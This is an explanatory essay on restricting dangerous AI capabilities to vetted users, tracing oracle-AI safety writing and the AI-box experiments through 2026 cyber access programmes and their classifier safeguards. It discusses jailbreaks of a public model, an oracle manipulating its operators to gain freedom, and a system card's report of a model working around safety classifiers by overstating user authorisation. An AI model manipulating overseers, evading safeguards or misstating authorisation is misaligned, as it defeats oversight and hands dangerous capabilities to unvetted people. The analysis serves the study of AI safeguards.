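# Vetted access to dangerous AI capabilities and the old idea of restricted operators

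## Oracle AI and the small team meant to run it

Vetted access means limiting an AI capability to people or organisations that have passed a check. In 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI both ran such schemes for cybersecurity, and Anthropic ran another for biomedical research. An engineer who has passed the check may get a model that will look for flaws in software and show how an attacker could exploit them. Anyone else who asks for this gets a refusal or an answer from a weaker model.

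The idea of restricting a dangerous machine to a few people is older than these companies. Since at least 2005, writers on the risks of advanced AI have discussed a system that would affect the world only by answering questions. They called it an oracle, and mostly assumed that very few people would be allowed to use it. Those people are its operators, a term that covers anyone allowed to give questions or tasks to a restricted AI system. Much of the early writing is about what could go wrong with the operators, even if the machine itself behaved as intended.

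### Why a machine that only answers looked safer

The main paper on the subject is *Thinking inside the box* (2012), a peer-reviewed article by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. They defined an oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions. They saw no strong reason why machine intelligence should stop at the human level. A system well beyond that level would have great power to steer the future, possibly towards flawed goals, and making its goals safe had proved harder than people expected. Restricting what the system could do was a way to gain some safety without first solving that problem.

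Bostrom later compared the oracle with two other designs, the genie and the sovereign, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a chapter summary for a reading group, gives his definitions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own, possibly to pursue long-range aims. The genie seems more dangerous than the oracle, and Bostrom argues that anyone who means to confine a genie tightly might do better to give it less contact with the world and ask it for blueprints instead.

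Bostrom (2005) had made a different case for the oracle nine years earlier. In *Re: Passive AI*, a post to the SL4 mailing list, he argued that an oracle's goal seems easier to write down. In his rough sketch, the oracle would find the most accurate answer it could within five seconds, using only specified circuits and sources of information, and print it on ten pages. He compared this with Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of an AI that would remake the world according to humanity's "extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Nobody knew how to specify that. An oracle would also let people ask what a more ambitious AI would do before they switched one on.

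Yudkowsky objected in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that a system cannot answer hard questions without goals. It has to choose what to find out, which lines of reasoning to follow and how to improve its own methods, and these choices require a powerful search for whatever works. The rule "have no effect except through your answers" is also hard to specify. If a designer makes every other effect infinitely bad, then every option, including doing nothing, scores minus infinity, because even a spinning hard disk slightly shifts nearby objects and chaotic physics can magnify those shifts. The rule then cannot rank the options, and the machine's behaviour is undefined.

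This is a good argument against a naive version of the proposal. It is weaker against the careful version than its tone suggests, because Yudkowsky allowed that someone might build an oracle but thought that making it match people's simple picture of one was a large problem in its own right. *Thinking inside the box* is hardly more optimistic. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

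### The people who ask

Even if an oracle AI answers truthfully and stays contained, someone has to ask it questions. Bostrom wrote on the SL4 mailing list that these people "would be in a very powerful position" and that the right to ask would obviously need limits, so that a terrorist couldn't ask for the best way to destroy the world.

Michael Wilson, the contributor Bostrom was answering, wanted tighter limits on access. He thought even a publicly known oracle open to experts was "hopelessly naive", because he expected that some fool would soon ask it how to build a self-improving AI to serve his own ends. He preferred an oracle that cautious and moral researchers built and used in secret. Bostrom replied that the question of who decides was hard but not unique to oracles, since somebody would control the first general AI whatever its design, whether a research institute, the Pentagon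 or the United Nations. That is true, but it doesn't settle who should decide.

In the third section of *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom treat people as the most vulnerable part of an oracle project. Their concerns fall into five groups, based on what goes wrong.

Carelessness is the most ordinary problem with operators. People give unclear instructions, set up a precaution wrongly, or relax after a long run without trouble, and a system built to answer whatever it receives may not catch the mistake. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom lists limited protection against foolish use by the operator as one of an oracle's weaknesses.

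Power-seeking operators would misuse an oracle deliberately, asking it how to get rich, win a war or outmanoeuvre a government. Bostrom warns in his book that an oracle is so powerful that it might give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. Genies and sovereigns carry the same risk, but a human operator can no longer hijack a sovereign once it is running, and it might even guard against foolish commands. An oracle lacks that independence, and the features that make it easy to contain also make it serve whoever has the right to ask. *Superintelligence 15* records Bostrom's conclusion that the order of safety among the designs is less obvious than it looks, partly because some of them depend so heavily on a single human.

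The oracle might also manipulate its operators, using flattery, threats, bribes or a show of goodwill to get them to give it more freedom. An oracle can affect the world only through its answers, so a capable oracle with goals of its own would have strong reason to use them this way.

An oracle's answer can be dangerous even when it is true and the person asking means well. Wilson wrote in 2005 that asking an oracle for a plan of action lets it reshape the world with you as the intermediary. The plan may do what the operator asked but also something nobody thought to rule out. An answer may also be useful to the wrong people. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes an oracle that advises a defender so well that the defender can now sabotage the attacker. The two have then swapped roles, and it is unclear which one the oracle should favour. Such answers are common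 in cybersecurity and biology because knowledge in these fields is often dual use, meaning that it can serve both protection and harm.

The fifth worry is rivalry from outside the project. Other groups will probably be close to building something similar, and a team that checks every question will move more slowly than one that does not. Grace writes in her notes to *Superintelligence 15* that the burden of human oversight may be small compared with the catastrophe it prevents, yet still too large for well-overseen systems to compete with freer ones. A team can therefore drop precautions that it knows are worth having.

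### The AI-box experiments

Manipulation is the only one of the five that people tried to test. In 2002 Yudkowsky kept meeting people who said they could not imagine any words that would make them release an AI from a sealed computer. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat against a gatekeeper who would resolve beforehand not to let it out, and to pay if the gatekeeper held firm for at least two hours. He played Nathan Russell for $10 in March and David McFadzean for $20 in July, and won both games.

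The rules, which Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game, favour the AI in some respects and the gatekeeper in others. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that it has provided one, and within the game the cure works. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released does not count, because the release must be voluntary. Afterwards neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, so that sceptics cannot read the transcript and decide that they would have held out.

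Yudkowsky played three more games before October 2008, when he described them in *Shut up and do the impossible!* By then people were offering him thousands of dollars to try. These gatekeepers seemed to him more curious than convinced that they could not lose. He won the first game, lost the next two and stopped, saying that he did not like the person he became when he started to lose. He would say only that he had used no special trick to win and "just did it the hard way".

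The gatekeeper released the AI in three of the five games. Yudkowsky played the AI in all five, and no transcripts are public. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They show that a determined human can persuade someone who was confident of refusing, but not how often this would happen, which arguments work, or whether the higher stakes explain Yudkowsky's two losses. They are also weak evidence about a real oracle, because a superhuman system might be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky, and a gatekeeper might be far more stubborn with the real world at risk than when playing for $20.

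Two of the rules matter more for the question of access than the score does. First, each game had one gatekeeper, who could not consult friends or refer the matter to a committee. Yudkowsky listed several versions with committees as ideas for later tests but left them for others to run. Second, the AI player did not win by getting a harmful answer past the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper accepted plans for a machine that a real AI could obviously use to escape, the game went on. The experiments therefore concern an operator who is talked into releasing the AI, not one who takes a dangerous answer home.

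### Six rules for asking

The remedies in *Thinking inside the box* are mostly rules about questions. Operators should ask narrow questions, preferably ones whose answers they can check, and avoid long conversations. They should cap how much the machine can send back. They should also publish their questions in advance and ask only those that win a supermajority vote.

Narrow questions reduce risk by leaving the machine few choices to make. A plan to end a famine involves thousands of choices, any of which the machine could make badly, while estimating the yield of one kind of wheat in one kind of soil involves hardly any. Short exchanges also give the machine less time to learn what persuades the operator. Yudkowsky advised anyone playing the AI to ask for at least two hours.

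Throttling is the only rule supported by some arithmetic. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, so *n* such answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ messages. Twenty answers allow about a million messages, fewer than the number of possible short sentences in English. A ten-page print-out of the kind Bostrom imagined in 2005 has room for tens of thousands of bits, enough for a moving appeal or a working computer program. But throttling also makes the oracle less useful, because nobody can get the design of a new drug from a handful of yes-or-no answers.

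Checking works well for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify. Anyone can confirm the factors of a huge number by multiplying them together, without trusting the machine that found them. This is a strong defence against a deceitful oracle, and *Superintelligence* adds a second, in which the operators compare answers from several oracles. But checking does nothing against answers that are dangerous in themselves. A program for breaking into a computer is very easy to check, because the operators can run it and see whether it gets in.

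The last two rules are aimed at the operators. Publishing a question before anyone asks it gives outsiders a chance to notice that it is foolish or self-serving. Requiring a supermajority prevents one ambitious or compromised team member from asking a question alone. These rules are sensible, but they are also the opposite of the secrecy Wilson wanted. Rivals can learn from a published list of questions what the oracle can do and where the project is heading. The supermajority rule also depends on a group being harder to manipulate than one person, which is plausible but was never tested in the AI-box games.

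None of the six rules addresses rivalry. If anything, they worsen it, since each makes the oracle slower or less useful than a competitor's machine.

A larger gap is that the plan does not specify whose supermajority is required. Somebody has to choose the voters, decide what counts as narrow, and deal with an operator who asks a forbidden question. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom recognised that institutions would have to handle such problems, and they left the design of those institutions outside the scope of their paper. That was reasonable when the machine did not exist, but it meant the rest of the plan depended on institutions nobody had designed.

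### After the public chatbot

Companies then began selling question-answering systems to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and other chatbots followed. Anyone with an account could now ask broad questions, talk for hours and receive pages of text at a time, without telling anyone the questions in advance. Almost none of the six rules survived. These early chatbots were far weaker than the superintelligence the oracle writers imagined, so dropping the rules was less reckless than it sounds. But developers no longer assumed that only a few people would operate the system, and later models kept the large user base.

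Vetted access revives part of the old idea of restricted operators. In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model, described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The general public got Fable 5, with training, filters and monitoring to stop it from helping with dangerous requests. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with these safeguards lifted in some areas. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for the less restricted version.

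No oracle writer proposed giving the whole public a limited version of the machine. Under vetted access, the dangerous capability is inside a product that anyone can use, so the safeguards have to hold against every user. The approved group is not a small team either. In April 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), that it was expanding its own scheme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. No committee can vote on every question from that many people. Axios, in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), described OpenAI as moving away from restricting what its models can do and towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. The 2012 paper proposed approving each question before anyone asked it, whereas the companies approve the person and then monitor what that person does.

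## Choosing what to withhold and how to separate it

Before a company can approve anyone, it has to decide which capability the approval unlocks and how to keep that capability from everyone else. How it separates the capability greatly affects how much vetting can protect. If the public cannot use a model at all, approving a dishonest applicant is one of the few ways its abilities could leak. But if the public already uses a restricted version of the same model, someone could also get around the restrictions, and checking applicants does nothing to prevent that.

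### Use without possession

Most of these schemes let people use an AI system without giving them a copy. Shevlane (2022) named this approach in *Structured Access* and compared it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. His main early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered to approved users over the internet.

Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from altering the system or building their own version, because a user who can do that can also remove the use controls. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, gives up most control over modification.

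Earlier debates about dangerous AI research were mostly about what information to publish. Shevlane thought this approach had limits for dual-use technology, because no amount of information lets people use the technology only for good. He pointed to DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried that its output was often offensive. Users could then either generate no text or find substitute code online and use the model in full. Keeping a model on the developer's own servers avoids this problem, because the developer can watch what users ask, block those who break the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

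Use controls can be built into the software or into the procedure for getting access. Shevlane wrote that a developer could keep a language model from being used for medical diagnosis by deleting medical text from the training data, or by keeping the text and turning away customers who wanted diagnoses. Deleting the text would also deprive medical students of the model's medical knowledge. They could still use it under the second approach, but only if the developer could tell them apart from the customers who wanted diagnoses.

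### Where to draw the line

Structured access leaves open who should benefit from it. In cybersecurity, one answer is differential access, which aims to help defenders more than attackers. Developers promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to riskier ones through customer checks, and deny the most dangerous to all but a few defenders. Who gets access depends on the defender as well as the model. A software supplier that can keep a powerful tool secure, and whose fixes protect thousands of customers, gets priority over a small business without that security or reach.

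The case against refusing everyone is that attackers can still steal a model, build one, or wait for an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Defenders who had no access in the meantime then face attacks they had no chance to prepare for.

This strategy is sensible, but it requires developers to sort capabilities by risk in a field where attackers and defenders do many of the same things. Anthropic published the categories it uses for Fable 5.

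| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
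| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing malware, installing patches | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Vetted access naturally suits high-risk dual use. A penetration tester attacks a client's systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses, and may write an exploit, a working method of attack, to prove that a weakness is real. A criminal does the same without permission. The two differ in who they are and what they are authorised to do, and the text of a request is poor evidence of either. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some techniques in the prohibited category, such as ways of avoiding detection, but blocks them anyway because they help attackers far more than defenders.

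The line also moves as other models improve, because Anthropic no longer counts finding a certain kind of flaw as high-risk once competitors can find it too. Its example is Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. Tricking a model into finding Log4Shell before any other tool could would have been serious, but today it would give an attacker nothing because every scanner detects the flaw. Restricting this sort of capability therefore delays attackers' access to it, perhaps not for long. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

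### Withholding the whole model

The simplest way to restrict a capability is to keep the whole model from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyberdefenders and providers of critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. This approach is the closest of the methods now in use to the restricted operators that the oracle writers pictured. Outsiders had no public version to trick, so they needed a careless or dishonest insider, or had to steal the model.

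Withholding the whole model because of a few dangerous skills also kept the public from using it for harmless work, such as writing ordinary code and helping with drug research. Defenders outside the group had good reason to want the dangerous skills, such as finding software flaws, but they lost access to those too. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get in. By early June the company had expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments.

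That growth weakens the method, since each new member is another possible source of leaks. But Anthropic never meant the arrangement to last. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Glasswing gave defenders time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. The company had said in April that it hoped to give all its users the same level of capability once its safeguards were strong enough, and it did so about two months later.

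### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, mainly classifiers, which are separate AI programs that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. When a classifier detects a risky request to Fable 5, the request goes instead to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and the user gets a notice. The classifiers look for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the practice of training a rival model on another model's answers.

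Passing a request to a weaker model disrupts users less than refusing it. An engineer whose harmless question triggers the classifier still gets competent help, while an attacker gets no more than Opus 4.8 could already provide. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions with Fable 5 involved no switch to the weaker model. The loss to ordinary users looks small on later models as well. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a test of scientific research tasks. The gap comes from tasks where Fable's safeguards took effect.

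But these averages don't show which users are most affected. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, because Anthropic no longer trusted a narrow list of weapons-related topics to catch everything dangerous. A biologist who paid for Fable 5 could therefore end up using the older model for most of a day's work.

Security engineers face a milder version of this problem. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band a safety margin. With a wide margin, someone who gets slightly past the classifier will probably reach only harmless material. A wide margin also causes more false alarms. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that Fable 5 might block some legitimate security work.

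The public already uses the model that has the dangerous capability, so this pairing can fail in a way that a sealed oracle could not. Jailbreaking a model means getting it to answer requests its safeguards are meant to block. Someone who jailbreaks Fable gets part of what approved users of Mythos get, without being vetted. Strict vetting for Mythos therefore achieves little if Fable is easy to jailbreak.

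The comparison favours Fable in one respect, because a jailbreak of a model on Anthropic's own servers is usually reversible. The company can block the account and retrain the classifier, although it can't take back an answer that the attacker has already saved. The oracle writers feared that a single mistake would be final, because a superintelligent machine that escaped could not be contained again. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to prevent every serious jailbreak, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. To help catch them, it stores all prompts and answers from these models for 30 days.

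### How well the classifiers hold

Before launch, Anthropic ran Fable 5 on a set of hacking tasks and found that the classifiers stopped it from making any progress when nobody tried to evade them. An outside partner then sent harmful requests with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. Anthropic also offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced none.

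These are good results, but the test conditions were easier than those a product faces after release. A thousand hours is about half of one person's working year, while a public product has to withstand attacks from many people for as long as it is on sale. The partner's test used single requests, whereas a patient attacker can spread a task over a long conversation. The most informative result may be the least reassuring one, that the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in only a brief period of testing.

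Within three days of the launch, researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On this account, the researchers had only got into the safety margin. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed with Anthropic that both were extremely strong.

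Anthropic's fix was a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure is little evidence of how well it blocks techniques nobody has reported yet. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Classifiers that block more misuse usually block more harmless work too, though better training can reduce the problem. TechSpot reported Anthropic's statement that the classifiers on the next version, Fable 5.1, raised fewer false alarms.

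The dispute over the Amazon bypass also showed that there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak scores higher if it takes attackers further beyond what their existing tools can do, works for more kinds of attack, needs less effort to turn into a real attack, or is easier to find out about. One that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, whatever its other features. That rule is reasonable, but Anthropic had just made the same argument in its own defence, so the rule would be more credible if outsiders did the scoring.

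Models, as well as users, can get around classifiers. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, a document on the model's safety and abilities, describes cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers during internal use, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic found this behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

The evidence suggests that current classifiers stop casual misuse and known tricks. There is much less evidence about how well they stop skilled attackers who have months to work. At the end of June 2026 nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but it had been public for only a few days.

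### Training a more permissive model

OpenAI relies partly on a separate model. In April 2026 it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-5.4 trained further to refuse security work less often and do some of it better. One new ability is binary reverse engineering, which means examining a finished program for flaws or hidden malware without its source code. OpenAI's scheme has several access tiers, each with its own entry requirements and limits, and only the highest tiers can use GPT-5.4-Cyber. Other approved customers get the ordinary models with fewer interruptions, so OpenAI also varies the safeguards on a single model, much as Anthropic does.

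One clear advantage of a separate model is that a jailbreak of GPT-5.4 cannot bring out skills that only GPT-5.4-Cyber gained from its extra training. This protection may be small, because the extra training may not have taught very much. OpenAI had already rated ordinary GPT-5.4 as "high" in cyber capability under its own risk framework, and part of what changed in the Cyber version was its willingness to help, which a jailbreak can also produce in the public model.

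The separate model also needs upkeep. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 little more than a week after GPT-5.4-Cyber, which left the specialised model a generation behind. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber two weeks later. Each variant also needs its own safety testing. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the American and British government testers to evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

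A permissive model usually fails because the company trusted the wrong person or could not see what that person was doing. OpenAI warned that it might limit access for customers whose prompts it does not store, and for those who reach the model through another company's platform, where it can see less about who is using the model and why. The model's own checks add little protection. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. A user who has passed the company's check once may therefore find it fairly easy to persuade the model that a particular attack is permitted.

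### Selling only the results

A company can also withhold the model and give customers only the finished work. Claude Security, an Anthropic product, scans a customer's code for flaws. Since August 2026, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans have been able to run these scans on Mythos 5 without access to the model itself. The customer chooses the code to scan and gets back a list of flaws, each with a category, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix. A person must approve every fix before it is applied.

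Anthropic argues that direct access to a model carries the most risk, because a malicious user can keep steering it towards harm. A customer who can only start a scan has no conversation through which to steer it. The company is working with security firms to build Mythos into their products with similar limits. A tool for repairing software, for example, would return patches but offer no way to ask for an exploit. The old rules for oracles required operators to ask narrow questions and cap the length of the answers. In these products, the developer writes the question in advance and fixes the form of the answer, so the restriction no longer depends on the operator's discipline.

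This method reaches many more defenders than direct access could, but they can do only what the product's designers anticipated. A list of patches doesn't help a penetration tester who needs to chain several small flaws into one attack to show a client that the danger is real.

The results can also be dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a vulnerability report or a patch. Claude Security is meant for code that the customer owns, but many organisations run the same open-source software, and a list of its unrepaired flaws is useful to anyone who has it. The product therefore needs some control over whose code customers submit, even if it needs less vetting than Mythos.

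### Leaving dangerous material out of training

All the methods so far depend on the developer keeping the model on its own servers. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes its models' weights, so it could not rely on filters or approved users for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Instead, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do.

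*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. Much of the skill probably came from general programming ability, which Moonshot had good reason to keep.

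Competing open models limit the benefit further. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which is also open, scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker who wanted the stronger tool could download that one. On its own, Moonshot could not lower the ceiling for open models, but it met its stated aim of not raising it, at least on this test.

Any protection from the cuts may also be temporary. Shevlane had warned that people with a model's weights can retrain it to learn what its developer deliberately left out. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it needs hardware too expensive for most amateurs, but one well-funded group could retrain it and publish the result. Moonshot could not recall the original or the retrained version. The UK AI Security Institute, as quoted by The Decoder, says the growing cyber abilities of open models pose "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse."

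Removing the material also gives every user the same weakened model, whether they are a hospital's security team or a criminal. Moonshot cannot restore the missing skill for the hospital without training or releasing another model. The other methods can give an approved defender more than the public gets, but only if the company can tell which applicants are defenders.

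## Admitting cybersecurity defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic chose about 50 organisations to use its strongest model for finding software flaws, while OpenAI offered less restricted versions of its public models to thousands of people who could prove who they were. By November the two schemes looked much more alike. Both had a lower tier that admitted individuals for defensive work and a higher one, with stricter entry, for people who attack systems with the owner's permission.

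### From invitation to application

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

In June Anthropic added to Project Glasswing about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare. A successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's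 *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Choosing members by how much harm an attack on them would do makes sense when there are few places. But in the same June announcement, Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools. No company can pick that many by hand, and most of them would not qualify as nationally important.

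Security professionals outside Glasswing could use the original Cyber Verification Program, which reduced the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models for vetted teams but did not include Mythos. Anthropic combined Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program on 6 October 2026, announcing the change in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, adds that Glasswing's existing members will move into the top tier of the new programme, while everyone else has to apply.

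### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules. All three tiers include the Mythos models but differ in how far Anthropic relaxes the safeguards.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, building ways to detect attacks, sorting and confirming reported flaws | Defensive work plus authorised penetration testing, imitating real attackers, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
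| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Number of users | No default limit for organisations; one for an individual | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but demand is causing delays | None |

Applicants for Defense Access must verify their identity, describe their security work and accept the terms. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and business registration number. Every tier requires login controls, and the upper two add rules about devices and background checks.

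Red Team Access requires evidence that the applicant works in cybersecurity defence, and the evidence depends on the kind of applicant. A security firm needs only one of the following in its own name: a recent credit in the CVE list (the public catalogue of known software flaws), an accreditation for testing, full membership of FIRST (an international forum of incident response teams), or authorisation to assign CVE numbers.

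A smaller firm with none of these must provide several documents instead. A company's own red team, meaning staff who attack its systems to test them, must show that the company has an established security programme and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. It also needs certified staff, public evidence of its work or a redacted test report. Government red teams face similar requirements but do not have to prove that a security programme exists.

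To get Specialized Access, an organisation must show that it has authority to test systems such as power grids, flight software or transfers between banks. It must also list what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each of these applications with the US government.

The biggest practical difference is between Defense and Red Team Access. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from the CyScenarioBench test. Without approval, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards.

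The classifiers won't block a dishonest applicant who gets Red Team Access from doing this kind of work, so Anthropic has to catch them at the application or through later monitoring. Wrongly approving someone for Defense Access does much less harm, which helps to justify deciding in two days.

Every tier still bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. The rule on stated intent will mostly catch people who carelessly reveal their purpose.

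Approval also covers only internal use, which means work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Anyone who wants to use the programme to serve customers needs a separate approval for each service or product, which takes about a week. Anthropic accepts applications for two arrangements:

- In a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude and give the customer only finished work that they have reviewed.
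- In a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool built on the model but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Only Defense Access is available for these products.

Anthropic does not yet accept products in which customers write their own prompts. If it did, an approved company could pass the capability on to people nobody had vetted. A company that serves customers without permission can lose its place in the programme.

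### Three applicants

Some bug hunters work alone, finding flaws in companies' software for rewards called bounties. A bug hunter with a paid Claude account, a passport and a phone can apply for Defense Access and may get an answer in two days. Independent bounty work counts as internal use, so it doesn't require a second application. On Pro, the cheapest paid plan, the bug hunter has to buy extra credits to use Mythos.

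The bug hunter can use the model to confirm that a flaw is real and judge how serious it is. But developing exploits requires Red Team Access, which individuals cannot get no matter how good their record is. This limits bounty work, because companies often want a working demonstration before they pay.

Anthropic sets no minimum age or number of staff for a security firm that has a recent CVE credit in its own name, so a bug hunter could meet the requirement on paper by registering a company and reporting the next flaw under its name. The company would still need an Enterprise or API account (an API lets a customer's own software send requests to the model) and would have to attest to the security controls. Anthropic could also refuse, since it warns that matching a description does not guarantee approval. Still, it seems odd that registering a company might help someone qualify when their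 skills haven't changed.

A two-year-old penetration testing firm with two certified testers but no CVE credit, accreditation or FIRST membership could still get Red Team Access through the route for smaller firms. That route requires business registration at least a year old, public information about the firm's services and at least two testers with certifications in offensive security. The firm must also supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. If one of its two testers left before it applied, the firm would no longer qualify.

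Approval alone would not let this firm attack its clients' systems, which is its job. For that it needs a separate approval for a managed service, which it can request only after joining the programme. The two steps should take about three weeks under Anthropic's targets, but Red Team reviews are running late. In the meantime, the firm can have Defense Access if it qualifies. Once it has both approvals, its testers can use Claude on a client's network and give the client a report, but they cannot let the client use the model.

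The third applicant is a company that runs a power grid. Anthropic states that Defense Access suits most companies that run critical infrastructure, and that running it does not qualify an organisation for Specialized Access, the top tier. The grid company can get Defense Access in about two days, with no default limit on users. This tier is enough for staff who investigate intrusions or examine suspicious software.

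If the company has its own red team, it can also apply for Red Team Access. It can cite a security obligation for its sector as proof of a security programme, and it must show its listing in the sector's registry. To test the systems that control the grid, it would probably need Specialized Access. It would have to explain why Red Team Access was not enough, limit the group to 25 people and wait for a review with no target date. The ban on physical damage would still apply, so a test must not break equipment.

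A grid company without a red team has a harder problem. Under Anthropic's rules, an organisation that relies on outside testers should have the testing firm apply instead. The two-person firm above might suit the grid company's office network, but its Red Team Access would not cover an attack on critical infrastructure. The grid company would have to find a testing firm with Specialized Access or hire its own team. Small utilities are the least likely to manage either, and they may have the weakest defences.

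### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's scheme began in February 2026, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals who passed an automated identity check met fewer refusals on cyber work. The check used a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed. OpenAI also gave more permissive models to a limited set of organisations.

The April expansion added tiers above this one, with GPT-5.4-Cyber at the top. Individuals applied through ChatGPT and companies through OpenAI's sales staff, TestingCatalog reported. OpenAI at first limited the new model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and people already in the scheme had to apply again to use it. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that this extra application "doesn't feel particularly different to me from Anthropic's Project Glasswing". He had a point about the top tier, but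 Glasswing had no equivalent of the automatic check below that tier.

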